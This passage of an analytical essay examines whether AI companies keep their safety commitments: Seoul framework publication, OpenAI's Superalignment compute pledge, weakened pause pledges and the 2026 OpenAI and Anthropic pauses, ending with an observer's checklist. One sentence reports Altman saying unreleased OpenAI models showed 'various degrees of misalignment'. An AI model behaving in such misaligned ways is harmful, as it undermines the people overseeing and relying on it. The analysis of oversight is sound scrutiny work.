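Some indicators are also better evidence than others. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but any company selling a product would do that. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. A company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to agree to this testing, because it might reveal something embarrassing.

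Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part. They also recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they were kept. Otherwise, a company can decide for itself whether it has succeeded. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding people who report security flaws, but did not say whether its AI systems were covered.

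### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are closer to a stop rule, because they cover halting both development and deployment. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, which is easy to check. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* set the deadline for publication as the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

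METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. So 60 percent of the signatories kept the promise at about the deadline. The total was still twelve in December, so none of the others had published a framework by then.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases, because IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as failing to honour the commitment. The commitment was about frontier models, even if Samsung could argue that its framework suited its products.

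In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework. Both were more than a year late. The institute did not grade the other six.

A lab can publish a framework that leaves out the most important promise, which is to halt development and deployment under stated conditions. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had therefore written down what the Seoul commitment required. METR recorded only whether such conditions existed, so some of the conditions in those six frameworks may be weak.

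Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence in a lab's favour, because it is easy to do and a lab that would stop development only when it had little to lose would probably publish one too. Failing to publish is stronger evidence against a lab, because the lab has not taken even an easy step.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made its best-known promise about resources in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

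Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI described it as a commitment of at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the company.

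This was a significant change, because safety work across a company can include filtering customers' requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway, whereas the original pledge was for research on an unsolved problem. The evidence that the team got less than it expected is fairly good, since its former leader complained under his own name and Fortune's sources agreed with him. Proving that OpenAI broke the pledge is harder, because the four years run until July 2027 and outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company had and how it used it.

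The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the original wording promised 20 percent of the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, that amount is about 7 percent of its total a year later and about 2 percent after two years. A pledge of resources is much easier to judge if it specifies the share of each year's total, the kinds of work that count and an outsider who will see the accounts.

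### Four developers and their pause commitments

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is the broadest recent judgment of whether companies still promise to stop. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute gathered the evidence from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

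One of its main findings was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. The details come partly from single reviewers. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One also noted that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments, and that Meta had also backtracked.

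The finding describes quite different changes in the same way. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. OpenAI's framework still required it to halt work on a Critical model, but with an exception concerning rivals. Both changes weaken a promise, but an observer could still ask OpenAI in August whether it had followed its rule. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, saying companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised documents permit more than the old ones did, but they do not amount to such a plan.

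Readers should also consider who did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

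The article carried no reply from any of the four developers. Anthropic had already defended its change in February, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front. In August, according to Axios, it said its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. Mistral, which came last, did reply, objecting that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. That is a fair point about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

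The index came out just before the companies began to pause work more often. The Future of Life Institute had observed that Anthropic and OpenAI supported a pause only if others joined, and that neither would commit to going first. Within weeks OpenAI paused work without waiting for others, and Anthropic later did the same. Their written promises had become weaker, but their conduct in the second half of 2026 was in some ways stricter than those promises required. An observer has to judge promises and conduct separately, because a lab that often pauses by choice may be safer than one that ignores its own strict rule.

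### Two pauses tested

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model that autumn are good cases to compare, because each company acted alone and to its own disadvantage.

| Question | OpenAI, Astra | Anthropic, pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rule come first? | Partly: its 2025 framework required a halt at the Critical level | No: Anthropic called the delay voluntary |
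| Did the trigger fire? | Not formally until 1 September, when OpenAI also declared the safeguards sufficient | No rule required this delay |
| Was the cost real? | Yes, some weeks' delay | Yes, at least six weeks and well over 100 staff moved |
| Did rivals go on? | Yes | Yes |
| Did outsiders confirm it? | Not publicly | Not publicly so far |
| Did the restart meet a stated condition? | OpenAI judged its own safeguards | Anthropic gave an earliest date but no standard |

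OpenAI's pause is good evidence that its leaders will act on an unclear test result, even while a rival says it doesn't need to pause. The cybersecurity threshold also seems not to have been their only worry. Axios reports that Altman told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

It is poor evidence that the framework binds the company. OpenAI decided what the trigger meant, when it had been met and whether the safeguards were good enough, and it was rewriting the framework at the time. According to Axios, the company explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a reasonable motive for a revision, but the timing is one of the warning signs. An observer might put the probability of this behavior at 0.7 for a safety-first lab and 0.4 for any other lab. Starting from even odds, that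 gives a probability of about 64 percent that OpenAI puts safety first.

Anthropic delayed even though no incident that week forced it to and Google was releasing new models, which shows that it will give up time. The staff transfers are the best evidence, because a company that only wanted publicity would not have needed them. The mention of a delay in Anthropic's prospectus is more believable than a blog post, but less so than an inspector's confirmation.

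The delay does not show that Anthropic would stop if a rule required it to, because no rule required this delay. It may also have set the company back less than it seems, since smaller experiments continued and the company wanted to finish its new computing system first. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would move an observer from even odds to about 67 percent. The difference from OpenAI's 64 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it would be wrong to rank the two companies by these figures.

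Both companies were also preparing to sell shares when they made at least some of these decisions. This could have made a pause either more or less attractive, since investors may fear a scandal as well as a delay. An observer who isn't sure which effect was stronger should not count the planned sales for or against either company.

Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than the original delay. If it extends the delay because a security or alignment test has failed, publishes the result and lets METR confirm it, that will be evidence that it puts safety first, because a lab that stops only when it has little to lose would be much less likely to do this. If it starts on time and says only that it is satisfied, outsiders will learn little.

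### A checklist

Before any pause:

- Save a dated copy of the rule in force when training begins, and of every later change.
- Note what triggers a stop, which work it covers, who decides, what permits a restart and which exceptions apply.
- Compare the date of each change with the dates of test results and model releases.

When a lab announces a pause:

- Find out whether the rule required it, and when the lab first knew of the problem.
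- List what stopped and what continued, including internal use and work on related models.
- Look for a loss that the lab would not otherwise have suffered.
- Check what its closest rivals were doing at the time.
- Ask who outside the lab confirmed the pause, what they saw, and whether they could publish without permission.

When work resumes:

- Compare the lab's reasons with the restart condition it gave earlier.
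- Check whether anyone outside confirmed the repair before the restart.

When there is no pause:

- Ask how many times the lab compared a model with a threshold and decided to continue.
- Look for late tests, missing reports and repeated exceptions.
- Find out whether safety staff have left or lost arguments, and whether they are free to say so.

For every answer:

- Estimate how likely a lab that stops only when stopping is cheap would have been to do the same.
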